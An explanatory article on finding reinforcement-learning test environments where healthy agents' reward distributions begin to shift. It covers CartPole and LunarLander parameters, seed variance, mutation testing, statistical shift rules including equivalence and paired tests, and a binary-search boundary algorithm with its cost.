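# Generating hard but plausible test environments at the boundary of reward-distribution shift

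## What are environment parameters, healthy agents and reward distributions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an *environment*, usually a simulation, and receives a number, the *reward*, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its rewards. Engineers use the method for robots, drones and self-driving cars, whose real operating conditions seldom match the simulation exactly. Testers therefore alter the simulation, for example by making an object heavier or gravity weaker, and check how the rewards change. They must decide how far to alter it. A slight change usually leaves the rewards as they were, while a drastic one can make every agent fail, even those trained correctly. Somewhere in between, the rewards of correctly trained agents start to differ from those in the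 unmodified simulation. An environment at that point is a *boundary environment* (some authors write "frontier"), and it is a natural place to look for tests that are hard enough to tell agents apart but still possible to pass.

### CartPole and LunarLander

A simulation of this kind runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to its next state. A run from a starting state to an end is an *episode*. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and in current systems a neural network usually holds it. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step *t* is

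$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here *r* stands for reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Testers usually omit γ and report the total reward per episode, averaged over several episodes.

CartPole is one of two small tasks that recur throughout this field. A hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright. According to *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a standard library of such tasks, the agent can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns one point. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the maximum score is 500.

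In LunarLander, a more complex environment, the agent steers a spacecraft down to a pad and can fire the main engine, fire one of two side engines, or do nothing. Under the rules in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the craft gains points for getting closer to the pad and for slowing down. It loses points for tilting, and a small amount for every frame in which an engine fires. It gains 100 points for coming to rest and loses 100 for crashing. An episode that scores at least 200 counts as solved. A clumsy landing therefore scores less than a clean one, whereas in CartPole two agents of very different skill can both score the maximum of 500.

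An *environment parameter* is a setting of the environment that a tester can change. The standard versions offer few of them. Gymnasium's CartPole lets the user widen or narrow the range of starting states but has no argument for gravity or for the masses. Its LunarLander accepts a value for gravity, between 0 and −12, and can add wind and turbulence. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, opened up many more. Their library, CARL, wraps familiar tasks and lists a default and bounds for each setting, among them these:

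| Task | Parameter | Kind | Default | Bounds in CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | mass of the cart | physics | 1.0 | 0.1 to 10 |
| CartPole | mass of the pole | physics | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| CartPole | length of the pole | physics | 0.5 | 0.05 to 5 |
| CartPole | range of starting states | start | −0.1 to 0.1 | none |
| LunarLander | vertical gravity | physics | −10 | −20 to −0.01 |
| LunarLander | main engine power | physics | 13 | 0 to 50 |
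| LunarLander | side engine power | physics | 0.6 | 0 to 50 |
| LunarLander | random push at the start | start | 1,000 | 0 to 2,000 |

People choose bounds like these, so they can differ between tools. CARL allows the lander's gravity to go as low as −20, while Gymnasium stops at −12. The lowest and highest values that a tester allows for a parameter are its *search limits*, and the search can't find a boundary that lies outside them.

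### Changed physics and changed starting conditions

The literature uses the term "test environment" for both the "physics" and "start" rows of the table. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that generate many unusual inputs to provoke failures. It defines a test input as either an environment configuration or an initial state, and its experiments include both. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the experiments vary only the car's initial position. In the driving simulator CARLA, 66 numbers describe each test, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

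The two kinds of change reveal different weaknesses. Suppose a tester widens CartPole's starting range from ±0.05 to ±0.1. The rules of the simulation stay the same, and the agent has probably encountered a pole leaning at 0.1 radians before, because an episode continues until the lean reaches about 0.21. If the agent now fails, it never learned to handle some states of the original task.

With a heavier pole, however, the same push in the same state leads to a different next state, so a policy that was right everywhere in the original task may be wrong here. The agent cannot observe the change directly, because none of its four observations is a mass. Benjamins and colleagues formalise this as a family of tasks with the same states and actions, in which a *context*, such as a friction or a payload, can alter how states follow one another, how rewards arise and where episodes start. The context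 normally stays fixed for a whole episode, while the state changes at every step. They also confirm that the best behaviour across contexts depends on information about the context, which an ordinary CartPole agent never gets. Poor results under changed physics therefore show how far the agent's skill transfers, but they are weak evidence of whether it learned its original task properly.

### Why a test needs a group of agents

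Training uses random numbers throughout, for instance to set the network's initial weights, to choose which actions to try and to place the agent at the start of each episode. A *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator. Running the same code with different seeds produces different agents, and the differences can be large.

Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, trained 20 agents for each combination of task and training algorithm, changing only the seed. On CartPole, agents trained with PPO averaged 500 points with a standard deviation of zero, while those trained with DQN, an older algorithm, averaged 414 with a standard deviation of 143. On LunarLander, the averages were 262 for PPO (standard deviation 16), 141 for a third algorithm, A2C (56), and 155 for DQN (84). The difference in score between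 two randomly chosen DQN agents on LunarLander has a standard deviation of about 119 points, more than the bonus for coming to rest.

These are *healthy agents*, meaning only that none of them had a deliberate fault. They can still perform poorly, and the average A2C or DQN lander scores well below the 200 points that count as a solution.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effect of the random seed with the effect of corrupting data passed between a simulator and the training program. They corrupted only a single value in some runs, and compared the outcomes with ten fault-free runs. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one wrong value changed the final return by a median of 197 points, less than the standard deviation of 259 across fault-free seeds. The fault also had a smaller effect than the seed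 on two of the other three tasks, but a slightly larger one on Pendulum (15 against 11). Even a fixed seed reproduces an agent only under identical conditions. Two builds of the same physics simulator on different machines differed by 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the first step, and the runs diverged from there.

A comparison between single agents cannot separate the effect of a changed environment, or of a fault, from luck. The remedy is to train *n* agents by the same recipe with *n* different seeds and evaluate them as a group. If R_i(E) is the average total reward of agent *i* in environment E, then R_1(E), …, R_n(E) make up the group's *reward distribution* in E. The *training environment*, E0, is the unmodified one in which the agents learned. A *reward-distribution shift* is a difference between the distributions of the same *n* agents in E and in E0. For example, three agents might score 500, 500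 and 480 in E0, but 500, 310 and 220 with a heavier pole. A tester with only the first agent would see no effect. A statistical test is needed to decide how large a difference must be to count as more than chance.

### Planted faults

Finding where rewards shift is useful in practice only if tests there reveal something. Software engineers check the quality of tests with mutation testing, an established technique that Gou and Lu trace to a 1978 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. A programmer plants a known fault in a working program, for example by changing a "less than" to a "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. The altered program is called a *mutant*. A test *kills* the mutant if it gives a different result on it, and a mutant that survives every test indicates a gap in the tests. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe the technique in *DRLMutation* as a measure of how well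 a set of tests detects injected faults.

In reinforcement learning, testers put a fault into the training, and the resulting agent is the mutant. Tambon and colleagues built 11 kinds of fault, most of them from published catalogues of real bugs. Some corrupt what the agent receives, by adding noise to the reward or repeating the previous observation. Others reproduce programming mistakes, such as leaving out the discount factor or failing to record that an episode has ended. The rest change the network's activation function or the optimiser that updates its weights.

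An environment then serves as the test. Tambon and colleagues credit that idea to Lu, Sun and Sun (2022), who compared one healthy agent with one mutant and declared the mutant killed if its average reward, divided by the healthy agent's, fell below 0.8. When Tambon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 pairs and a threshold of 0.9, A2C agents trained on CartPole with noise in every reward fell below the threshold in only a quarter of the pairs, so an engineer who had trained one pair would most likely have missed the fault.

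Healthy agents are the fixed baseline in such a comparison. Their spread shows how much variation is normal, which is needed to judge whether a mutant's score is unusual. It also makes sense to use only healthy agents when searching for new test environments, mainly because this takes less computation. Tambon and colleagues used up to 12 variants of their faults and 20 agents for each, so running the mutants as well would have raised the number of agents per candidate environment from 20 to as many as 260. Using only healthy agents also keeps the search from favouring any particular fault, including faults nobody has thought of. However, the resulting boundary describes only healthy agents, and the search does not measure where a mutant's rewards start to shift.

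### Too near and too far

Scores in the training environment, E0, aren't enough to determine whether a fault has harmed a policy. In Gou and Lu's experiments, 728 runs with corrupted data passed both learning-curve checks. When they tested the final policies in a clean copy of E0, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free agents. The faults may have done those policies no harm, or E0 may have been too easy to reveal it. CartPole scores, for example, can't distinguish between two agents that both reach 500.

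Changing the parameters might lead to a different verdict on a mutant, and Tambon and colleagues formulated the problem this way for reinforcement learning. Environments close to E0 will probably lead to the same verdict as E0 itself, so testing in them adds little. Environments far from E0 may make any agent score poorly, healthy or not, in which case a low score is no evidence of a fault. The useful tests, if there are any, lie between the two. Searching for them by brute force takes a lot of computation. Benjamins and colleagues tested trained agents at 22 values of each parameter, from a tenth of the default to 2.2 times the default, but varied one parameter at a time. CARL lists six CartPole settings besides the starting range. Combining 22 values for each of the six gives about 113 million environments, and testing 20 agents in each would take more than two billion runs.

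Random sampling takes less computation, but Tambon and colleagues expect it to produce many trivial environments. For example, a cart mass drawn uniformly from CARL's range has about an 80% chance of being more than double the default. They did not run a random search to test this expectation. Kang and colleagues, who were trying to provoke failures in a single agent, found that random testing outperformed many purpose-built methods, particularly on simple tasks. The case for a guided search is therefore stronger when each evaluation takes a lot of computation or there are many parameters.

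Tambon and colleagues propose looking for the tipping point along each parameter where the rewards of healthy agents begin to shift. The idea comes from boundary testing of ordinary software, in which, as *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) describes it, testers pick inputs at the borders between ranges that a program should treat differently. That paper extended the practice to programs without a complete specification, and *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) automated the search on small functions, such as one for dates. A trained agent similarly lacks a complete specification, since no document states the pole mass at which its rewards should drop.

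The analogy is limited because Tambon and colleagues do not assume that environments on the boundary are more likely to kill a mutant. They treat the boundary as a better choice than a random point when a tester can run only a few environments, and they assume that rewards change fairly smoothly as a parameter changes.

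## When does a reward distribution count as having shifted?

Rewards usually change gradually as a parameter changes. As CartPole's pole gets heavier, a few agents may lose a few points at first, and later most agents lose many. The boundary's location therefore depends on the rule for deciding whether two sets of scores differ. Tambon and colleagues compared three such rules. They first applied the rules to scores from healthy agents and mutants. Then, in the search for boundary environments, they used the rules to compare healthy agents' scores in E0 with their scores in a changed environment E. Changing the rule altered both the verdicts on mutants and the environments the search produced.

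### Ratios, rewards and distances

The simplest rule is to check whether the ratio of average rewards falls below 0.9. In a boundary search, the ratio for agent *i* is R_i(E)/R_i(E0). Tambon and colleagues require at least 80% of the ratios to fall below the threshold, so at least 16 of 20 agents must each lose more than a tenth of their reward. The rule ignores how much healthy agents normally vary. It also fails when rewards are negative, as they can be in LunarLander. An agent that falls from −50 to −100 has a ratio of 2, which looks like an improvement.

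A statistical test on the rewards avoids both problems. The version that Tambon and colleagues use comes from Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, a mutation-testing tool for neural networks such as image classifiers. The tool trains 20 copies of the original network and 20 of the faulty one and compares their accuracy. Tambon and colleagues put reward in the place of accuracy. Suppose *n* scores in E0 have the average m₀ and the standard deviation s₀, and *n* scores in E have the average m_E and the standard deviation s_E. The usual two-sample *t*-test divides the difference in averages by its expected random error:

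$$t = \frac{m_0 - m_E}{s\sqrt{2/n}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_0^2 + s_E^2}{2}}$$

The *p-value*, calculated from *t*, is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. Humbatova and colleagues calculate it with a generalised linear model instead, which gives nearly the same answer for two groups. The reward test requires p below 0.05.

A small p-value does not mean a large difference, because with enough agents even a trivial difference becomes significant. The test therefore has a further condition on *Cohen's d*, the difference in averages measured in standard deviations:

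$$d = \frac{m_0 - m_E}{s}$$

Unlike *t*, d does not grow with the number of agents. The rule requires d to have an absolute value of at least 0.5, or half a standard deviation, so gains count as well as losses. For example, a lander in weaker gravity might burn less fuel and score higher, which would shift the rewards without making the test harder.

The last condition concerns *power*, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. The conventional minimum is 0.8. Humbatova and colleagues excluded fault types from their final scores when power fell below 0.8. Tambon and colleagues mark such cases with the same symbol as "not killed". A boundary search that did the same would record inconclusive results as "no shift" and place the boundary farther out.

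Because the reward test compares averages, it can miss a change that ruins only a few agents. Their low scores pull the average down, but they also increase *s*, by which the test divides. Deleting these outliers would throw away the evidence, so Tambon and colleagues also tried comparing whole distributions, using the *Hellinger distance*. To calculate it, a tester sorts the scores into intervals. If p_i is the share of one group's scores in interval *i* and q_i the share of the other's, the distance is

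$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Tambon and colleagues print the formula without the square roots of p_i and q_i, and the omission matters when comparing two groups of ten agents. If all twenty scores fall in different intervals, the groups do not overlap and the standard formula gives 1, but the printed one gives 0.32.

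In the distance test, the tester draws two samples of ten from the 20 healthy agents and calculates the distance between them, which measures ordinary variation. The tester then calculates the distance between ten healthy agents and ten mutants or, in a boundary search, between ten scores from E0 and ten from E. Repeating both steps many times gives one set of distances within the healthy group and another between groups. The tester compares the two sets using the same conditions on p and d as before.

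This procedure can detect a change in spread that leaves the average alone, for instance when half the agents improve and the other half get worse. But its p-values are hard to trust because all the samples come from the same few agents. The distances are therefore not independent, and more repetitions make p smaller without adding agents. The distance also reaches its maximum once two groups occupy separate intervals, whether they are 5 points apart or 500, so a negligible change can produce the maximum distance if the intervals are narrow. Noisy training can also affect the test. Tambon and colleagues describe LunarLander mutants that scored clearly below their healthy partners in a majority of pairs but passed both statistical tests, probably because the healthy agents differed so much from one another.

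### How many points is a shift in LunarLander?

The figures for healthy LunarLander agents show how strongly the reward test depends on this variation. With 20 scores on each side, *t* must exceed about 2.02 for p to fall below 0.05. Since d equals *t* multiplied by √(2/n), significance requires

$$d > 2.02 \times \sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.64$$

If the standard deviation of scores is the same in E as in E0, the smallest significant change in the average reward is 0.64 standard deviations. The table compares this change with a 10% loss, the amount that matters for the ratio rule.

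| Algorithm | Average reward in E0 | Standard deviation | 10% of the average | Change needed for p < 0.05 | Change needed if power must also reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 262 | 16 | 26 | 10 | 15 |
| A2C | 141 | 56 | 14 | 36 | 51 |
| DQN | 155 | 84 | 16 | 54 | 76 |

The test detects a shift once PPO agents lose 4% of their average reward, but DQN agents must lose 35%. If both lost points at the same rate as the side engine weakened, the DQN boundary would be about five times as far from E0. That difference would reflect DQN's more erratic training, not a better ability to cope with a weak engine. The ratio rule reverses the order of the boundaries because it requires a drop of a tenth, which is more points for PPO agents than for the others, given PPO's higher average.

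The last column assumes that the tester calculates power for the observed difference. Power is then the strictest of the three conditions, requiring d to reach about 0.91. The requirement that d be at least 0.5 has no effect with 20 agents per group, because every significant difference already exceeds it. It starts to matter at 32 agents per group. Beyond that, adding agents no longer reduces the necessary change, which stays at half a standard deviation (8, 28 and 42 points).

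A tester can also start from a change worth detecting and work out how many agents that takes. For a two-sided test at level α with power 1 − β, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\left(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and each *z* is a quantile of the normal distribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, applies this calculation to its own training runs. A gain of 5 percentage points needs about 16 seeds per group, and a gain of 2 points about 99. It also warns against putting the wrong σ into the formula. The variation between checkpoints of one run is not the variation between runs. Detecting a 20-point change in LunarLander with 80% power would take about 10 PPO agents, 123 A2C agents or 277 DQN agents.

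Twenty agents are more than most researchers train. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) looked at the 18 papers from one major 2022 conference that used a standard set of simulated robots, and found that 11 relied on three to five runs. Yet even 20 may be too few where training sometimes fails outright. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, trained every method with 20 seeds in eight environments. The 95% confidence interval for the final score shrank from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 22% with five. In the hardest environments, the interval was still about 30% with 20 seeds because an agent occasionally learned nothing useful. Small samples can also look more precise than they are. In two environments, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

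These formulas assume roughly bell-shaped scores, which is often wrong. Mathieu and colleagues plotted 30 scores for each of four algorithms on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and most of the distributions had several peaks. They use a permutation test, which needs no assumption about the shape. It shuffles the scores between the two groups many times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. Their method, AdaStop, can begin with five runs per algorithm, for example, and add five more at a time until it finds a difference or reaches a limit. For a small number of runs, its guarantee covers differences between distributions but not differences between means. Mathieu and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it doesn't matter for detecting a shift in a reward distribution. Stopping early would save less work in a boundary search, where the same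 trained agents are used in every environment and extra scores require only more simulation.

On Hopper, ten runs of each algorithm were enough to distinguish the algorithm SAC from two competitors. When SAC was compared with PPO, the test reached its limit of 30 runs each without finding a difference. Mathieu and colleagues report that these two algorithms perform equally, but they are more careful when describing the method, where they say that a test that reaches its limit cannot decide which algorithm is better.

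### Showing that nothing has changed

The same mistake is easy to make in a boundary search. If the average reward of 20 DQN agents falls by 40 points in a changed environment, the reward test finds no significant difference and the search treats the environment as unshifted, even though the drop is a quarter of the agents' average reward. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains how to support a claim of sameness directly.

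*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. The standard procedure, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), tests separately whether the difference is above −δ and whether it is below δ. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

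A tester can then give three answers instead of two. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) does this when comparing robot policies that take one calculation step per action with policies that take several. The policies count as equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin, and as different if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For a boundary search, this would give an inner region where rewards have stayed the same for practical purposes, an outer region where they have shifted, and a band between them where results from the available agents are inconclusive. The boundary is then this band, and its width is useful to know because testing more agents should narrow it.

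Equivalence is expensive to establish. If the true difference is zero, the formula in Knopov and Shvai for the number of runs in each group is

$$n \geq \frac{2\sigma^2\left(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{(1+\pi)/2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where π is the power. At the 5% level and 80% power, this comes to about 17.1σ²/δ². Suppose a tester decides that 20 points in LunarLander do not matter. Certifying an environment as unshifted would take 11 PPO agents, 135 A2C agents or 303 DQN agents. Conversely, 20 agents can certify a margin of about 15 points for PPO, but only 52 for A2C and 78 for DQN. A margin of 78 points would allow DQN agents to lose half their average reward.

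Knopov and Shvai became interested in the problem through a failure of this kind. An earlier experiment by Knopov compared two training methods for an image model, with two runs each. The results differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. With the variance observed in those runs, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence. It needed about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. That number is very uncertain because the variance came from just four runs, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 3,542. A boundary search that already has 20 scores in E0 can estimate the spread much more reliably.

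Repeated testing affects claims of equivalence and claims of difference differently. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) applies TOST to three pairs of agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. It does not correct for multiple tests because its conclusion requires all three to succeed. In a search for any significant difference, however, each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Comparisons within one search share the same agents and the same scores from E0, so the true figure would differ, but an apparent boundary still deserves a second check with fresh episodes.

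### Comparing each agent with itself

The *t*-test above treats the two sets of 20 scores as if they came from 40 unrelated agents, but a boundary search has only 20 agents and measures each one twice. An agent that lands well in E0 will probably land fairly well in slightly stronger gravity too. It makes more sense to use a *paired* test, which calculates each agent's change, R_i(E) − R_i(E0), and tests whether the changes centre on zero.

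How much pairing helps depends on the correlation ρ between an agent's two scores. If both sets of scores have standard deviation σ, the agents' changes in score have standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A high correlation removes most of the variation between agents, because an agent that scores poorly on one set tends to score poorly on the other. With ρ = 0.5, the smallest significant change for 20 LunarLander agents would drop from 10, 36 and 54 points to about 7, 26 and 39. With ρ = 0.9, it would drop to 3, 12 and 18, and showing equivalence within the 20-point margin for DQN would take about 31 agents instead of 303.

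Correlations this high do occur. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) trained simulated governments with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one training objective, the estimated effect on the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, was −0.039. For the same simulations, the paired analysis gave a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027, while an analysis that ignored the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018, which was too wide to establish the direction of the effect.

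Sharma's pairs are separately trained policies that share a seed. A boundary search compares a trained agent with itself, so the paired scores might match even more closely near E0. The match could weaken farther from E0 if the agents that do best in normal gravity are not the ones that do best in strong gravity. Sharma notes that pairing becomes less efficient than independent runs if the correlation turns negative. Even a negative correlation would not justify returning to the ordinary *t*-test here, because the scores still come in pairs, and a test that ignores the negative correlation would report too many shifts.

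A paired permutation test does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. If the environment made no difference, each agent's change would be as likely to be positive as negative. The tester flips the signs of the changes in every possible combination, and the p-value is the fraction of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the real one. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) uses this test with seven shared seeds, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations and a smallest possible p-value of 2/128, or about 0.016. Twenty agents give about a million combinations, but with five or fewer, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

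*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses the test for language models, points out that it still assumes the changes are symmetric around zero when the environment has no effect, and that equal averages are not enough. A significant result could therefore mean that many agents gained a little and a few lost a lot. For a boundary search, this is not really a false positive, because it is also a shift in the distribution.

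The original rule's requirement that Cohen's d be at least 0.5 limits the benefit of pairing, because d measures a change against the spread between agents, which pairing does not reduce. DQN's score would still have to change by 42 points, even if a paired test could detect a change of 18. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the changes instead, but then the number of points that 0.5 represents depends on the correlation between paired scores. A margin in points, chosen before the search, means the same thing for PPO and DQN and does not grow when an algorithm trains erratically.

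### Perfect scores and rare crashes

The 20 PPO agents on CartPole all score 500 in E0. If they all score 499 in a changed environment, both standard deviations are zero, so d is infinite even though each agent lost only one point. If they all still score 500, d is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

*The Latent Bridge* (2026) has the same difficulty with game-playing agents that always choose their top-ranked action and so often repeat the same game exactly. It reports Cohen's d only when both groups vary. If only one group varies, it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. If neither varies, it gives no p-value. These conventions are sensible, but they don't settle whether one lost point matters, whereas a margin does, even when the scores don't vary.

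When only a few agents fail, the *t*-test can miss the shift even if the agents had zero spread in E0. Suppose all 20 agents score 500 in E0, and with a heavier pole one drops to 100 while the rest still score 500. The average falls by 20 points, but that drop also creates all the spread that the test divides by, so *t* is exactly 1 however many points the agent loses. If several agents lose the same amount, at least four of the 20 must fail before the *t*-test reports a shift. The minimum is six for the sign-flip test and 16 for the ratio rule. Pairing does not help here because the agents had no differences in E0 to remove.

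Averaging over episodes can hide failures in the same way. Suppose a crash in LunarLander brings an episode's total to −100, and every other episode earns the usual average. If all PPO agents began to crash in one landing out of 40, their average would fall by about 9 points, which is too little for the reward test to detect. DQN agents could begin to crash in one landing out of five without detection, because their average would fall by 51 points and the test only detects drops of at least 54. An engineer would surely want to know about either change.

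Some methods that researchers recommend for comparing algorithms make this problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified video games, reports the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This describes typical performance well and keeps a few lucky runs from inflating the result. With 20 agents, however, it would discard the five worst, which are likely to include the first agents to fail near a boundary.

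Counting failures separately is a better safeguard. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for image classifiers that carries over fairly easily. It addresses a flaw in DeepCrime's rule, which compares average accuracy, so adding easy images can dilute a difference that was significant before. In one experiment, a test set of 800 handwritten digits killed a mutant, but the mutant survived when 100 more images were added. Kim and colleagues instead count, for each image, how many original and how many faulty networks classify it correctly. They compare the counts with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of such a split by chance. If 17 of 20 original networks and 11 of 20 faulty ones are right, p is 0.082. With 18 instead of 17, p is 0.031, and the image kills the mutant. Adding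 images cannot undo that result, though each one is another opportunity for a false alarm. The method lets the tester require several such images before declaring a mutant killed.

A boundary search could use starting positions in place of images and safe landings in place of correct answers. If all 20 agents land safely from a position in E0, at least five of them must crash from it in E for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. The test would therefore detect a position that has become dangerous for many agents, but not one that is dangerous for only one agent in 20.

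Detecting rare crashes also requires many episodes. An agent that crashes in 2% of its landings has an 82% chance of getting through ten episodes without a crash. Giving every agent the same ten episodes makes comparisons fairer, but then no agent will face a dangerous starting position outside those ten. More episodes solve this problem but do not replace more agents. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that its 200 test questions do not count as 200 independently trained models.

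## How does a search find the boundary of the shift?

To find the boundary, a tester applies a rule for recognising a shift at a series of parameter values, using each result to choose the next value. Tambon and colleagues choose the values by *binary search*, which halves the remaining range with every test. Their algorithm, Generate Bounds Environments, takes a group of healthy agents, the training environment E0 and the search limits of each parameter. It first changes one parameter at a time and then tries combinations.

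### One parameter at a time

The algorithm sets one parameter to its upper search limit and leaves the others at their defaults. If the healthy agents show no shift there, it keeps the limit as a test environment and moves on. If they do show a shift, the boundary lies between E0 and the limit, so the algorithm tests the midpoint. A shift at the midpoint means the boundary is closer to E0, so the midpoint becomes the new far end of the range. Otherwise, the midpoint becomes the new near end. The algorithm stops halving the range when the two ends are closer together than a chosen precision, and returns the near end. It then repeats the process towards the lower limit.

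Suppose a parameter has a default of 1 and an upper limit of 10, and rewards shift at every value above 5. The test at 10 finds a shift. With a precision of 0.1, the search then takes seven midpoints:

| Midpoint | Shift? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | yes | 1 to 5.5 |
| 3.25 | no | 3.25 to 5.5 |
| 4.375 | no | 4.375 to 5.5 |
| 4.94 | no | 4.94 to 5.5 |
| 5.22 | yes | 4.94 to 5.22 |
| 5.08 | yes | 4.94 to 5.08 |
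| 5.01 | yes | 4.94 to 5.01 |

The algorithm returns 4.94. In general, a range of width *W* and a precision of ε require log₂(*W*/ε) midpoints, rounded up.

The near end is the last value at which the test found no shift, so healthy agents there should still perform roughly as they do in E0. At fine precision, the choice of end hardly matters, since 4.94 and 5.01 are almost the same environment. It matters more at coarse precision. If the search stopped after its first midpoint, the far end would be 5.5, where every agent might already be failing in some tasks. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, describe a frontier by its two ends, which are nearby configurations with opposite outcomes, although their agents continue to learn in each new environment. Reporting both ends would be useful here too, because it shows how precisely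 the search located the boundary.

The search doesn't use mutants because every comparison is between the same healthy agents in two environments. Once the environments are fixed, the tester runs all the mutants in the same set and can compare how many environments kill each one. Leaving mutants out of the search also reduces the compute it needs. Tambon and colleagues run each agent for ten episodes, so a test with 20 agents takes 200 episodes and the eight tests above take 1,600.

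Tambon and colleagues' printed pseudocode differs from this description in one place. It calculates the midpoint but applies the shift test to the far end of the range. In the example, it would test 10 and move the far end to 5.5, then test 5.5 and move it to 3.25. The test at 3.25 finds no shift, so the far end stays there while the near end moves towards it. The result lies somewhere between the boundary and the point halfway to it from E0. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes an ordinary binary search and calls one of the resulting environments "at the limit of being different" from E0. An implementation based on the pseudocode should test the midpoint instead.

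### Combinations of parameters

With two parameters, the search along the axes produces up to four points, one in each direction from E0. The second stage takes two neighbouring points and averages their parameter values. For example, if a heavier cart and a heavier pole each have a boundary, the new candidate has half of each increase. If the candidate shows a shift, the algorithm bisects between it and E0; otherwise it keeps the candidate unchanged. Tambon and colleagues count eight points after one round, or a *depth* of one, and 16 after two. They used a depth of one to limit computation.

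Keeping an unshifted candidate saves tests, but the candidate may be far from the boundary. Let *x* and *y* be the increases in two parameters, and suppose that each on its own causes a shift above 4. The candidate between the two axis points is then about (2, 2), and what happens there depends on how the parameters combine:

| Shift occurs when | At (2, 2) | Point returned | Boundary where *x* = *y* |
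|---|---|---|---|
| *x* > 4 or *y* > 4 | no shift | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| *x* + *y* > 4 | on the boundary | about (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| *x* + *y* + *xy* > 4 | shift | about (1.2, 1.2) | (1.2, 1.2) |
| *x* and *y* differ by more than 4 | no shift | (2, 2) | none |

In the first row the parameters do not interact, and the algorithm goes only halfway to the boundary. Greater depth doesn't help, because the next candidates, (3, 1) and (1, 3), lie on the same straight line between the axis points and are also unshifted. The second stage therefore finds a real boundary only when two changes together do at least as much harm as the sum of their separate effects. A simple remedy would be to treat the diagonal like an axis, testing the corner where both parameters reach their limits and bisecting from there.

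CartPole contains an exact example of the case in the last row. If a tester doubles the mass of the cart, the mass of the pole and the force of each push, the accelerations stay the same and so do the rewards. Each change might have a boundary when made alone, but there is none along the line where all three change in proportion.

Interactions between parameters can also hurt performance. *$H_\infty$ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trained *CartPole* policies with a pole length of 0.5 and a cart mass of 1, then tested them on a grid of lengths from 0.2 to 2.0 and masses from 0.4 to 2.0. The learned policies were more robust than a classical linear controller except where the pole was short and the cart was light. The paper suggests that the same push has a stronger effect there, which the policies had not learned to handle. A search that changes only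 one parameter at a time from its training value would not test that combination.

### The cost compared with a grid

If a search covers two parameters like the one in the example, each of which can move nine units up or down, the four directions need at most eight tests each, or 32 in total. The second stage adds four tests if no candidate shows a shift, and at most 28 if all four do. At 200 episodes per test, plus 200 to measure the agents in E0, the search takes between 7,400 and 12,200 episodes.

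A full grid over two parameters with a spacing of 0.1 has 181 values per parameter, or 32,761 environments. Testing them all would take about 6.6 million episodes, over 500 times as many as the search. The difference is smaller for a single parameter in one direction, where the search takes 1,600 episodes and the grid takes 18,000.

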